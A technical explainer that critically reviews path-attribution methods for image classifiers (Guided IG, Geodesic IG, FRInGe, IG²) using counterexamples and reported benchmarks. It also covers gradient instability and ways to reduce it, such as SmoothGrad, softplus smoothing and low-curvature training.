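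If the sideways part changed direction at random from step to step, it would average out and leave scores near 0.5 each. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared gradients at different points on the line for a picture of a house finch and found them correlated. The sideways part therefore accumulates, and the researchers conclude that pixels irrelevant to the prediction receive scores.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a gradient in a random direction would typically be almost 400 times as long as its component along a given line, so a factor of ten is small by comparison. Large scores of opposite sign can also be correct. If the model is $5.5x_1 - 4.5x_2$, its gradient is the one in the example, and 5.5 and −4.5 are the correct scores.

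### Moving the flattest pixels first

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path that minimises

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t) \right| dt$$

This is the path integral from before, but with every contribution counted as positive. Finding the minimum would require the gradient at every possible image, so they use a greedy substitute, Guided IG:

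1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10 per cent whose gradients are closest to zero.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, until the image has covered its share of the total distance for this step. If they arrive too soon, select the next 10 per cent using the same gradients.
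4. Multiply each pixel's movement by its gradient and add the result to its score.
5. Compute new gradients and repeat until the image is complete.

The experiments used 200 steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image must run in sequence, whereas IG's steps can run in parallel.

Under this rule, a pixel tends to move while its gradient is small, which keeps its score small. By completeness, the scores must sum to the total change in output, so the pixels that move last receive most of it. This makes the heatmaps look cleaner, whether or not the pixels that moved early were irrelevant.

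Guided IG keeps every pixel between its baseline value and its final value, but the image can stray far from the straight line. Halfway along the path from a black baseline, the image in IG is a uniformly dimmed photograph, whereas in Guided IG some pixels may be at full brightness and the rest still black. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues place anchors at equal intervals on the straight line and run Guided IG separately between each pair of neighbouring anchors. With more anchors, the result comes closer to ordinary IG.

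Guided IG keeps completeness, sensitivity, dummy and implementation invariance. It also preserves symmetry, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so the algorithm always moves them together. This list does not include linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues state that path methods satisfy linearity, but Lundstrom and colleagues define path methods as using a path that depends only on the baseline and the input, while the path in Guided IG also depends on the model.

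The product $x_1x_2$ shows how Guided IG can violate linearity. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, Guided IG moves both features together and gives each a score of 1/2. Adding $0.01x_1$ to the model changes its output by at most 0.01 over this range, and under linearity the scores should become 0.51 and 0.5. But the gradient at the baseline is now $(0.01, 0)$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. That movement has no effect while $x_1$ is still 0, so $x_2$ scores 0 and $x_1$ gets the full 1.01.

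Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on 165 retinal images, comparing the heatmaps with regions people had marked. The scores below measure how well a heatmap separates marked pixels from unmarked ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the path methods started from a black image.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Open Images | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
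| Edge detector, ignoring the network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

On photographs, Guided IG scored higher than IG, but an edge detector that doesn't use the network came within about 0.1 of Guided IG. On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors scored lower than the edge detector, and it needed anchors to outscore IG. Another test shows the network only the highlighted regions and records its confidence. In that test on Open Images, Guided IG without anchors again scored lower than IG (0.634 to 0.694), while the version with 40 anchors scored 0.734.

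They also devised a test that needs no human marking. They follow a path from an image through two random points and back to the image, and add up each pixel's scores from the three legs. The average over all possible closed paths is zero for every pixel, because each path has a reverse that cancels it, so they treat any non-zero total as error. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of Guided IG was between 19 and 28 per cent of IG's, depending on the network. But a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would have no error on this test. Guided IG is designed to keep scores small, so some of its advantage may come from that.

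### Measuring distance by the output

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for a shortest path instead of following a step-by-step rule. They start with the half-moons task, in which a small network decides which of two interlocking crescents a point on a plane belongs to. The trained network's output changes steeply across the decision boundary but is nearly constant on each side, so Salek and Enguehard expect points deep inside one region to receive similar scores. IG gave some of these points a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other. Its straight-line paths to those points ran mostly through the area where the output changes steeply.

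Their method, Geodesic IG, replaces the line with a geodesic, a shortest path under a chosen way of measuring distance. That rule, called a metric, uses the model's Jacobian $J$, which for a single output is just the gradient written as a row. The length of a path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\big|\, dt$$

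The expression inside the last integral is the speed at which the output changes. Length therefore measures the total rise and fall of the output, as if a hike were measured only by the metres climbed and descended. A level stretch adds no length, even along the side of a steep hill.

Salek and Enguehard infer that shortest paths avoid steep regions as far as possible, but the formula does not imply this. No path can be shorter than the difference in output between its endpoints, and every path along which the output never reverses direction has exactly that length, however steep the regions it crosses. For the product $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight line has length 1, as do the path that moves $x_1$ first and the path that moves $x_2$ first. All three are shortest paths, yet they give the features scores of (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Salek and Enguehard acknowledge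 that their metric is degenerate and that shortest paths are not unique where the model is flat, but the same ambiguity also arises where it slopes.

The paths avoid steep regions because of the two approximations used in practice. For inputs with few features, the method scatters points over the space and links each to its nearest neighbours, 15 of them in the half-moons task. Each link's weight is its ordinary length multiplied by the average size of the gradient along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the chain of links from baseline to input with the lowest total weight. Unlike the metric above, this weight also counts sideways movement on a slope. The chosen path therefore crosses flat regions where it can and takes a short route over the boundary.

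This also explains why points in the same region get similar scores. Moving through a region where the model's output is flat adds almost no length to a path, so the paths to all of these points can cross the boundary at the same place, where crossing adds the least length. The scores then reflect the boundary at that crossing, which may be far from the point being explained.

Images have too many dimensions for a network of scattered points. For these, Salek and Enguehard begin with points $\gamma_i^0$ on the straight line and shift them to new positions $\gamma_i$ that make the following energy small:

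$$E(\gamma) = \sum_i \Big( \|\gamma_i - \gamma_i^0\| + \beta\, \|\nabla f(\gamma_i)\| \Big)$$

The first term keeps the path near the line, the second penalises large gradients, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. (The paper has a minus sign before $\beta$, which would reward large gradients, contrary to its description.) An optimiser searches for good shifts by adjusting a probability distribution over them. Salek and Enguehard call the result a heuristic because minimising this energy is not the same as minimising length.

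Shifted points can leave the box between baseline and input. Geodesic IG can therefore give a black pixel a nonzero score even when the baseline is black, because the pixel can brighten and then darken again along the path. In one photograph from the Geodesic IG paper, the method highlights black jets that IG misses. Guided IG cannot score such pixels because it never changes a pixel that already has its final value.

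Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness guarantees sensitivity only when no feature reverses direction along the path, although Salek and Enguehard state that every path method satisfies sensitivity. On a path with detours, features that end where they started can receive the attribution that should go to the one feature that changed.

### Half-moons and photographs

For the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard used 10,000 points, 8,000 of them for training, and repeated the experiment at noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65. They ranked the points by the sum of the absolute scores of their two coordinates. Purity is the share of the top half that the network assigns to the upper crescent. The table shows the area under the curve of purity against noise, where a perfect result is 0.6 and random scores give about 0.3.

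For photographs, they used 100 images from the Pascal VOC collection, a ConvNext network and a black baseline. They masked the highest-scoring pixels, from 1 to 65 per cent of the image, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell and its log-odds after masking. Higher numbers are better in every column except the last.

| Method | Half-moons purity | Drop in probability | Log-odds measure | Seconds per photograph |
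|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Occlusion (cover part of the input, record the change) | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| Geodesic IG, linked points | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, optimised path | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |

On photographs, Geodesic IG improved on IG by 29 per cent in one measure and 15 per cent in the other, but took 840 times as much computing time. The results have no confidence intervals and cover only one network. Guided IG did worse than IG in all three tests, whereas Kapishnikov and colleagues found the reverse with different networks and measures.

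The half-moons result is little evidence that the individual scores are right. When no scores cancel, the sum of their absolute values equals the size of the change in output, so ranking by that sum only recovers the network's classification. A method that attributed the whole change to the horizontal coordinate would do just as well.

### Should scores be allowed to cancel?

Purity rewards methods whose scores do not cancel because Salek and Enguehard regard cancellation as a fault. They propose an axiom against it, No-Cancellation Completeness:

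$$\sum_i |a_i| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The axiom rules out hidden cancellations between contributions. The paper's main theorem is that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic under the paper's metric.

A linear function is enough to check the claim. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, and let the input move from $(0,0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. The slope is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ everywhere, so every path gives scores of 1 and −0.5. These add up to 0.5, the change in output, as completeness requires. But their absolute values add up to 1.5, so no path can satisfy the axiom.

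This case meets the theorem's conditions, which are continuous derivatives, a nonzero gradient along the path, and the existence of a geodesic. The function has a constant gradient of $(1, -1)$, which satisfies the first two. The straight line raises the output steadily from 0 to 0.5, so no path is shorter under the metric and the line is a geodesic. According to the theorem, the absolute scores on this line should add up to 0.5.

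The proof's error is the claim that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. A path from $(0,0)$ that stays parallel to $(1,-1)$ can only move along the line $x_2 = -x_1$, which does not pass through $(1, 0.5)$. The proof uses the standard geodesic equation, which requires a metric that gives movement in every direction a nonzero length. Here, movement at right angles to the gradient has zero length.

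Half of the theorem holds if "geodesic" means only a path that runs parallel to the gradient. On such a path, every feature's contribution has the same sign, so nothing cancels. But for most pairs of baseline and input no such path exists, and the other half of the theorem still fails. For $x_1 + 2x_2$, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives scores of 1 and 2, which do not cancel, although its direction $(1,1)$ is not parallel to the gradient $(1,2)$.

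Even for linear models, No-Cancellation Completeness also conflicts with the combination of dummy, completeness and linearity, all of which IG satisfies. Dummy and completeness require that the whole change of 1 in the function $x_1$ be attributed to the first feature, and the whole change of −0.5 in $-x_2$ to the second. Linearity then requires attributions of 1 and −0.5 for their sum, which No-Cancellation Completeness rules out.

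Giving up negative scores would be a mistake here, because $x_2$ does lower the output. Setting it back to 0 raises the output from 0.5 to 1, so a score of −0.5 matches its effect exactly.

Some cancellation does come from the path alone, as when the earlier detour around the unit square gave the product $x_1x_2$ scores of −1 and 2. Non-decreasing positivity already rules out that result while still allowing opposite signs for features that have opposite effects. The noise measure of Kapishnikov and colleagues is also less strict than the axiom. For $x_1 - x_2$, the straight line achieves the measure's lowest possible value, 1.5, so the measure gives no reason to prefer another path.

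For nonlinear models, however, a path that minimises noise can hide real opposition between features. Suppose an alarm sounds when there is smoke, $x_1$, unless someone presses mute, $x_2$, so that $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$. The baseline is no smoke and no mute, and the input to explain has both features at 1. The output is 0 at both points. IG gives smoke a score of 1/2 and mute a score of −1/2. The gradient at the baseline is $(1, 0)$, so Guided IG changes mute first, which has no effect because there is no smoke. It then adds the smoke, which has no effect because the alarm is muted, so both features score 0.

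Geodesic IG's shortest path, under the weights it assigns to links, is the same path. Its total weight is 1, compared with about 1.15 for the straight line. The scores of zero satisfy No-Cancellation Completeness, even though releasing the mute button would set off the alarm.

### A path between predictions

Guided IG and Geodesic IG both require someone to choose a baseline image. The method in *FRInGe* (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) instead uses a baseline prediction that represents "no information", in which the network gives every class the same probability (0.001 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes). It then alters the photograph step by step until the network's prediction approaches this baseline.

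The first task is to plan a route from the original prediction $p$ to the uniform prediction $q$. The probabilities in a prediction add up to 1, so the squares of their square roots do too. This means that the list of square roots is a point on a sphere of radius 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc between the two points on that sphere:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}, \qquad \theta = \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_c q_c}$$

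Squaring each entry of $s(\alpha)$ converts it back to a prediction. If the network is initially certain of one class among 1,000, the prediction halfway along the arc gives that class a probability of about 0.52 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. FRInGe places waypoints along the arc, about 125 in this example with the settings used for ResNet-18.

Each waypoint is a list of probabilities, and the method has to find an image that produces it. At the current image, it computes the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the network's prediction and the next waypoint. Simply following $g$ would be the obvious choice, but FRInGe first solves

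$$(G + \lambda I)\,v = g, \qquad G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

and then moves the image a short way along $-v$. Here $J$ contains the gradients of all the class logits, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $p$ is the current prediction. The matrix $G$ estimates how strongly a small change to the image would alter the whole prediction. Solving the equation holds back movement in directions where the prediction is very sensitive, and $\lambda$ discourages large changes to the pixels. Further limits cap how far the image and the prediction may move in one step. Two extra terms compare neighbouring pixels, one to keep the changes smooth and the other to smooth the image itself.

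FRInGe scores each pixel by multiplying the gradient of the target logit by the pixel's change in value at each step and adding the products along the path. It then reverses the sign because the path runs from the photograph to the reference.

The route between predictions is defined exactly, but the images follow it only roughly. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, can measure how far the final prediction is from uniform. For 1,000 classes, it ranges from 0 for a uniform prediction to 6.9 for a certain one. Without the cap on pixel movement, the average at the end of the path was 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.4 for ResNet-50, which is about the value for a prediction split evenly between 90 classes. Adding the cap generally left the final prediction further from uniform.

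Completeness applies to the image that the method reaches, and even there the steps can be too coarse for the scores to add up to the change in output. With the cap on, the total was off by 1 per cent for ResNet-18 and 42 per cent for ResNet-50.

The smoothing terms also matter more than the name of the method suggests. Without them, replacing plain gradient steps with the equation above did not improve the heatmaps of ResNet-18. One test restores pixels in order of score and checks whether the network's confidence keeps pace with the scores. Plain steps reached 0.414 on this test, the equation alone 0.399, and the equation with both smoothing terms 0.597, where higher is better. Preferring smooth changes is an assumption about images, so part of the gain comes from that assumption rather than from the model.

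The full method took 44 to 319 seconds per image on an NVIDIA H100 processor, depending on the network, whereas IG with 300 steps took 2 to 15 seconds. A variant that needs less computation, FRInGe-B, treats the prediction as a choice between the target class and everything else, which replaces the slow part of the calculation with a simple formula.

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to construct both the path and the baseline. The method takes a real image from another class as a reference, such as a handwritten 6 when explaining a 5. It then alters the 5 step by step so that its activations in the network's penultimate layer become more like those of the 6. These steps form the path, and the final image is the baseline. Unlike a Guided IG path, this one can leave the box between its baseline and the input.

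On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with annotated objects, against 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG. Part of this gain comes from using another image for contrast, since a method that draws straight lines from dataset images scored 0.666. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their search follows the procedure of an adversarial attack, which looks for small changes that alter a prediction. They remove the limit on the size of the change and argue that the resulting image stays close to real data.

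### Strange inputs and unequal comparisons

Adversarial attacks succeed because networks respond strongly to some patterns that people barely notice. A path that follows the network's gradients can drift into such patterns. In a trial of FRInGe on one photograph, the version with plain gradient steps and no smoothing made the network much less certain, but the final image looked almost the same as the original, so a person would still find information in it.

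The other methods carry a similar risk. Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced anchors partly to keep their path away from inputs too unlike the training data. Their poor result on retinal images shows that a path without anchors can harm attributions, but it doesn't show which images along the path were responsible. Salek and Enguehard warn that their path may move far from meaningful inputs if $\beta$ is too large.

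Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, argue that changing the path leaves the underlying problem unsolved. The theory of path methods assumes that each point on the path lies between a feature's absence and its full presence. It is unclear what "absence" means in an image, so nobody knows whether the intermediate images satisfy that assumption. They write that Guided IG came closest to addressing this but changed the path without checking the features on it. Other researchers constrain the path to a learned data manifold.

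Salek and Enguehard defend using the model to determine the path. If a classifier relies on a misleading shortcut, a path confined to realistic images may hide the shortcut, whereas a path shaped by the classifier can expose it. This argument is reasonable for some shortcuts, but the alarm example shows that a model-shaped path can also bypass the interaction that explains the output.

A path that depends on the model can also make two nearly identical models appear to rely on different features, even if every image on both paths is realistic. The outputs of $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_1$ and $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2$ never differ by more than 0.01 when both features lie between 0 and 1, but Guided IG gives the first model scores of 1.01 and 0, and the second model scores of 0 and 1.01. Someone comparing two versions of a retinal classifier this way might conclude that the new version relies on a different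 part of the eye, when only the order in which Guided IG moves the pixels has changed. IG uses the same line for both models and gives scores of (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51).

With FRInGe and IG², the baseline can also differ between models, so even the totals may measure different changes in output. One remedy is to compute a path for each model and score both models along both paths. A difference that appears on both paths is more likely to come from the models than from the choice of path. In the example, moving $x_2$ first gives the two models scores of (1.01, 0) and (1, 0.01), and moving $x_1$ first gives them (0.01, 1) and (0, 1.01), so the apparent reversal disappears.

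## Curvature makes gradients unstable

Guided IG and the other methods that bend the path still rely on gradients at individual points. Some researchers object that the output surface can be so rough that a gradient measured at one point may be wrong a tiny distance away. The surface's curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

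Consider a model with two features and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1, while $x_2$ only adds a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01. Yet the gradient for $x_2$ is $10\cos(1000x_2)$, which reaches 10, while the gradient for $x_1$ is always 1. A gradient heatmap can therefore give $x_2$ a score ten times as high as $x_1$. Moving $x_2$ by 0.003, about half a wavelength, can change its gradient from 10 to about −10.

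Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs nearly removes the ripple's effect. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to $x_2$, the average slope for $x_2$ is the original slope multiplied by $e^{-(1000 \times 0.005)^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. A slope of 10 shrinks to 0.00004, while the slope for $x_1$ stays at 1.

IG also averages gradients, but along a path. For the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the exact IG score of $x_2$ is $0.01\sin(1000)$, or about 0.008. The path crosses 159 complete waves, so the numerical approximation depends heavily on the number of steps.

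| Number of steps | Computed score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.084 |
| 159 | 8.5 |
| 300 | −0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Exact integral | 0.008 |

With 50 steps, the sampled points are more than three wavelengths apart, and the score is ten times too large. With 159 steps, the points are almost exactly one wavelength apart, so most of them land where the slope is close to 10.

A completeness check catches the error here, because with 50 steps the two scores add up to 1.084 instead of 1.008. But if a third feature contributes the opposite ripple, $-0.01\sin(1000x_3)$, and all three features go from 0 to 1, the errors for $x_2$ and $x_3$ cancel. The scores then add up to the correct total, 1, for any number of steps. With 159 steps, $x_2$ and $x_3$ score 8.5 and −8.5, but the check still passes. A better test is to compare each feature's score at two different step counts.

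Exact integration does not always help either. Suppose the ripple depends on the difference between the features, as in $f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the features are equal, so the ripple stays at zero, but the gradient is $(11, -10)$ throughout and the exact IG scores are 11 and −10. If we lower $x_2$ at the input by $\pi/1000$, about 0.003, the line crosses half a wave and the positive and negative slopes cancel. The scores become 1 and 0, although the output is 1 for both inputs.

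### Shattered gradients

Deep networks can have this kind of roughness even before training. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied networks of ReLU units with random weights. In their simplest networks, which had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer, they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input did not help predict the slope at the next.

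The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from input to output. Each route contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. Two inputs therefore have similar gradients to the extent that they activate the same routes. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs both activate a quarter of them. Each layer then halves the share of one input's active routes that are also active for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

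The problem is much milder in residual networks, where extra connections carry a signal past each layer unchanged. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. At 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

This analysis holds at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Their assumption about shared units also fits unrelated images better than near-duplicates, which activate mostly the same units. In a trained network, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients along the path to an image of a house finch were correlated, unlike white noise. The shattering result shows that depth can make a surface rough, but a trained classifier's roughness has to be measured separately.

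### A limit on how fast the gradient can turn

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) connects the stability of a gradient heatmap to the shape of a level surface, the set of all inputs that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so as we move along the surface, the gradient can turn only as fast as the surface bends. Principal curvatures measure this bending in a set of perpendicular directions. For a sphere of radius $r$, they all equal $1/r$.

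The theorem concerns networks with softplus units. Softplus is the function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

It resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the corner rounder. Let $p$ be an input, and consider the part of its level surface that lies inside a small ball around $p$. Assume that this part is connected and that the gradient's length on it never falls below some positive number $c$. Write $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$ for the gradient of the output $g$, rescaled to length 1. Then every point $p_0$ on this part of the surface satisfies

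$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on that part of the surface, and $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two points within that part. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $c$. Rescaling the gradient is harmless because it leaves the pixels' relative scores unchanged.

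The second inequality shows why softplus helps. The curvature is at most the size of the second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient. In a softplus network, the second derivatives are at most $\beta$ times a quantity that depends on the weights. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and this bound goes to infinity. Replacing ReLU units with softplus units therefore gives a finite bound on the curvature, and lowering $\beta$ reduces that bound as long as the gradient does not become much shorter.

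Saturation also amplifies the effect of curvature on the gradient's direction, because that effect is inversely proportional to the gradient's length. On a plateau the gradient is short, so small second derivatives are enough to turn it through a large angle.

Two nearly identical images with the same output can have very different attribution maps, because the path between them along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line.

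The theorem's upper limit can be far above the actual change. In the ripple example, the principal curvature reaches 10,000. The route from a crest of the level curve to the nearest point where the ripple is steepest is about 0.010 long, so the limit is about 102. The rescaled gradients at those two points differ by only 1.34 and, because each has length 1, could never differ by more than 2. The theorem can therefore guarantee that a heatmap is stable when the limit is low, but a high limit doesn't prove instability.

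### Averaging the gradient

SmoothGrad applies the averaging from the ripple example to photographs. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and averages their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method, recommends about 50 copies and a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. It motivates the method mainly with a plot in which partial derivatives fluctuate sharply along a very short segment between two images that look the same to a person. The paper judges the smoothed heatmaps only by eye, and it conjectures that these fluctuations cause the visual noise. The scattered pixels might instead matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which applies SmoothGrad with similar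 settings, described the question as still open in 2025.

Fifty copies may be too few. In the ripple example, the gradient for $x_2$ varies between −10 and 10 from copy to copy. Its true average is almost zero, but an average over 50 copies is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the gradient for $x_1$. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing the network by replacing its ReLU units with softplus units while computing the heatmap, leaving the trained weights unchanged. Setting the softplus parameter $\beta$ to around 1 worked well in their experiments. This method takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. In their tests, the two methods gave similar protection against misleading changes to the heatmap.

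They prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single unit. Let $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. The slope of the ReLU is a step, 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones. Averaging a step over noise gives the noise's cumulative distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If the noise follows a particular distribution close to the Gaussian, this curve is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which is the slope of softplus with parameter $\beta$. The weights scale the noise by $\|w\|$, so averaging gives the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter $\beta/\|w\|$.

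The proof does not extend to deeper networks, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps there. Even in a single layer with several units, the same noise corresponds to different values of $\beta$ for units whose weight vectors have different lengths. The one-unit case also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is that the heatmap's pattern can change. Every gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ is a multiple of $w$, so smoothing can change only the heatmap's brightness.

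*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a limit on how much SmoothGrad scores can change, for networks of any depth. If the output always lies between $-F$ and $F$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the scores by at most $2Fr/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit applies to the average over all possible noise, not to an average over 50 noise samples.

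### Training a network that bends less

One can train a smoother network instead of smoothing the explanation. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) limit how much the gradient can change between any two inputs, even if their outputs differ. The change is at most the length of a path between the inputs multiplied by the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To lower this limit, they reduce the Hessian in three ways: they shrink the weights during training (weight decay), use softplus units, and penalize the Hessian itself.

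Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. For this reason, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses the exact penalty only on tabular data. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the Hessian's size from how much the gradient changes along a random direction, which takes one extra backward pass.

They tested the combination on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise to each image, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the heatmaps before and after.

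| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for low curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| IG | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The ordinary network's gradient map changes substantially under mild noise, so instability is also a problem after training. The correlations may understate it, because Dombrowski and colleagues took absolute values before comparing the maps. A pixel whose gradient flipped from 10 to −10 would count as unchanged. Moderate weight decay improved the network's accuracy, but applying any of the three techniques too strongly reduced it.

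A small Hessian is not always a sign of a straighter surface. Dividing a model's output by ten also divides its Hessian by ten, but the heatmap keeps its pattern. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{C}_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon}$$

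The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the surface is roughly quadratic near the input, moving a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most about $r\,\mathcal{C}_f$ times its original length.

To keep this curvature low, they limit how much each layer can stretch its input and let training choose the $\beta$ of each softplus unit, with a penalty on large $\beta$. Ordinary softplus grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so they subtract $\log 2/\beta$ from it, which makes the unit approach a straight line instead. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and compared several methods.

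| Training method | Gradient length | Curvature | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | about 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4 | about 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3 | about 160 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | about 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | about 350 |
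| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | about 500 |

When the input moves a distance of 0.01, the approximate limit on the gradient's relative change is 2.7 in the standard network and 0.25 in the best one. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, gradients in the low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable as in the standard network, close to the prediction.

On its own, the special architecture reached the same curvature as softplus with weight decay, which took no extra training time. It reached lower curvature only with the gradient penalty, and training then took 3.5 times as long as standard training. The gradients here are of the loss, so they mix the logits of all classes, whereas a heatmap usually explains one logit or probability. The method also does not cover attention layers, which transformers use.

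Adversarial training has more serious drawbacks. It trains the network on images altered slightly to increase the loss as much as possible. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it made heatmaps more stable under noise but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. Srinivas and colleagues saw accuracy fall by only half a point, probably because they used much smaller changes. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.1, while Bhusal and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by 0.1, which can produce a length of about 5.5.

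Bhusal and colleagues also divided the change in the heatmap by the change in the logits. By this measure, adversarial training made gradient and IG maps less stable on all three of their datasets. This result is hard to interpret because adversarial training is meant to make logits change less, which raises the ratio even if the maps are no less stable. Blurring the activations of an intermediate layer during training reversed part of the increase. For gradient maps on a set of clothing images, adversarial training raised the ratio from 11.03 to 13.12, and blurring lowered it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, blurring made almost no difference (2.55 to 2.54).

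### Do flat minima give smoother outputs?

A flat minimum in weight space may also make the output surface smooth, but the evidence is strongest for the length of the gradient. Ma and Ying bound the input gradients at the training points and, under additional assumptions, at nearby inputs. In their experiments, training with larger steps and fewer examples per step tended to give smaller gradients with respect to both weights and inputs. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) also connects curvature in weight space to input gradients. Its theory assumes a relationship between the two, based on earlier measurements and supported by the paper's experiments.

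Limiting the gradient's length does not limit curvature, so a short gradient can still be unstable. For example, the functions $0.01\sin(1000x)$ and $10\sin(x)$ both have slopes between −10 and 10, but the slope of the first changes a thousand times as fast.

It is also unclear how well limits at training points carry over to new images. Srinivas and colleagues found gradients more than ten times as long on test images as on training images. Part of that gap may arise because they measured the gradient of the loss, which nearly vanishes when a network is confident and correct, as networks usually are on their training data.

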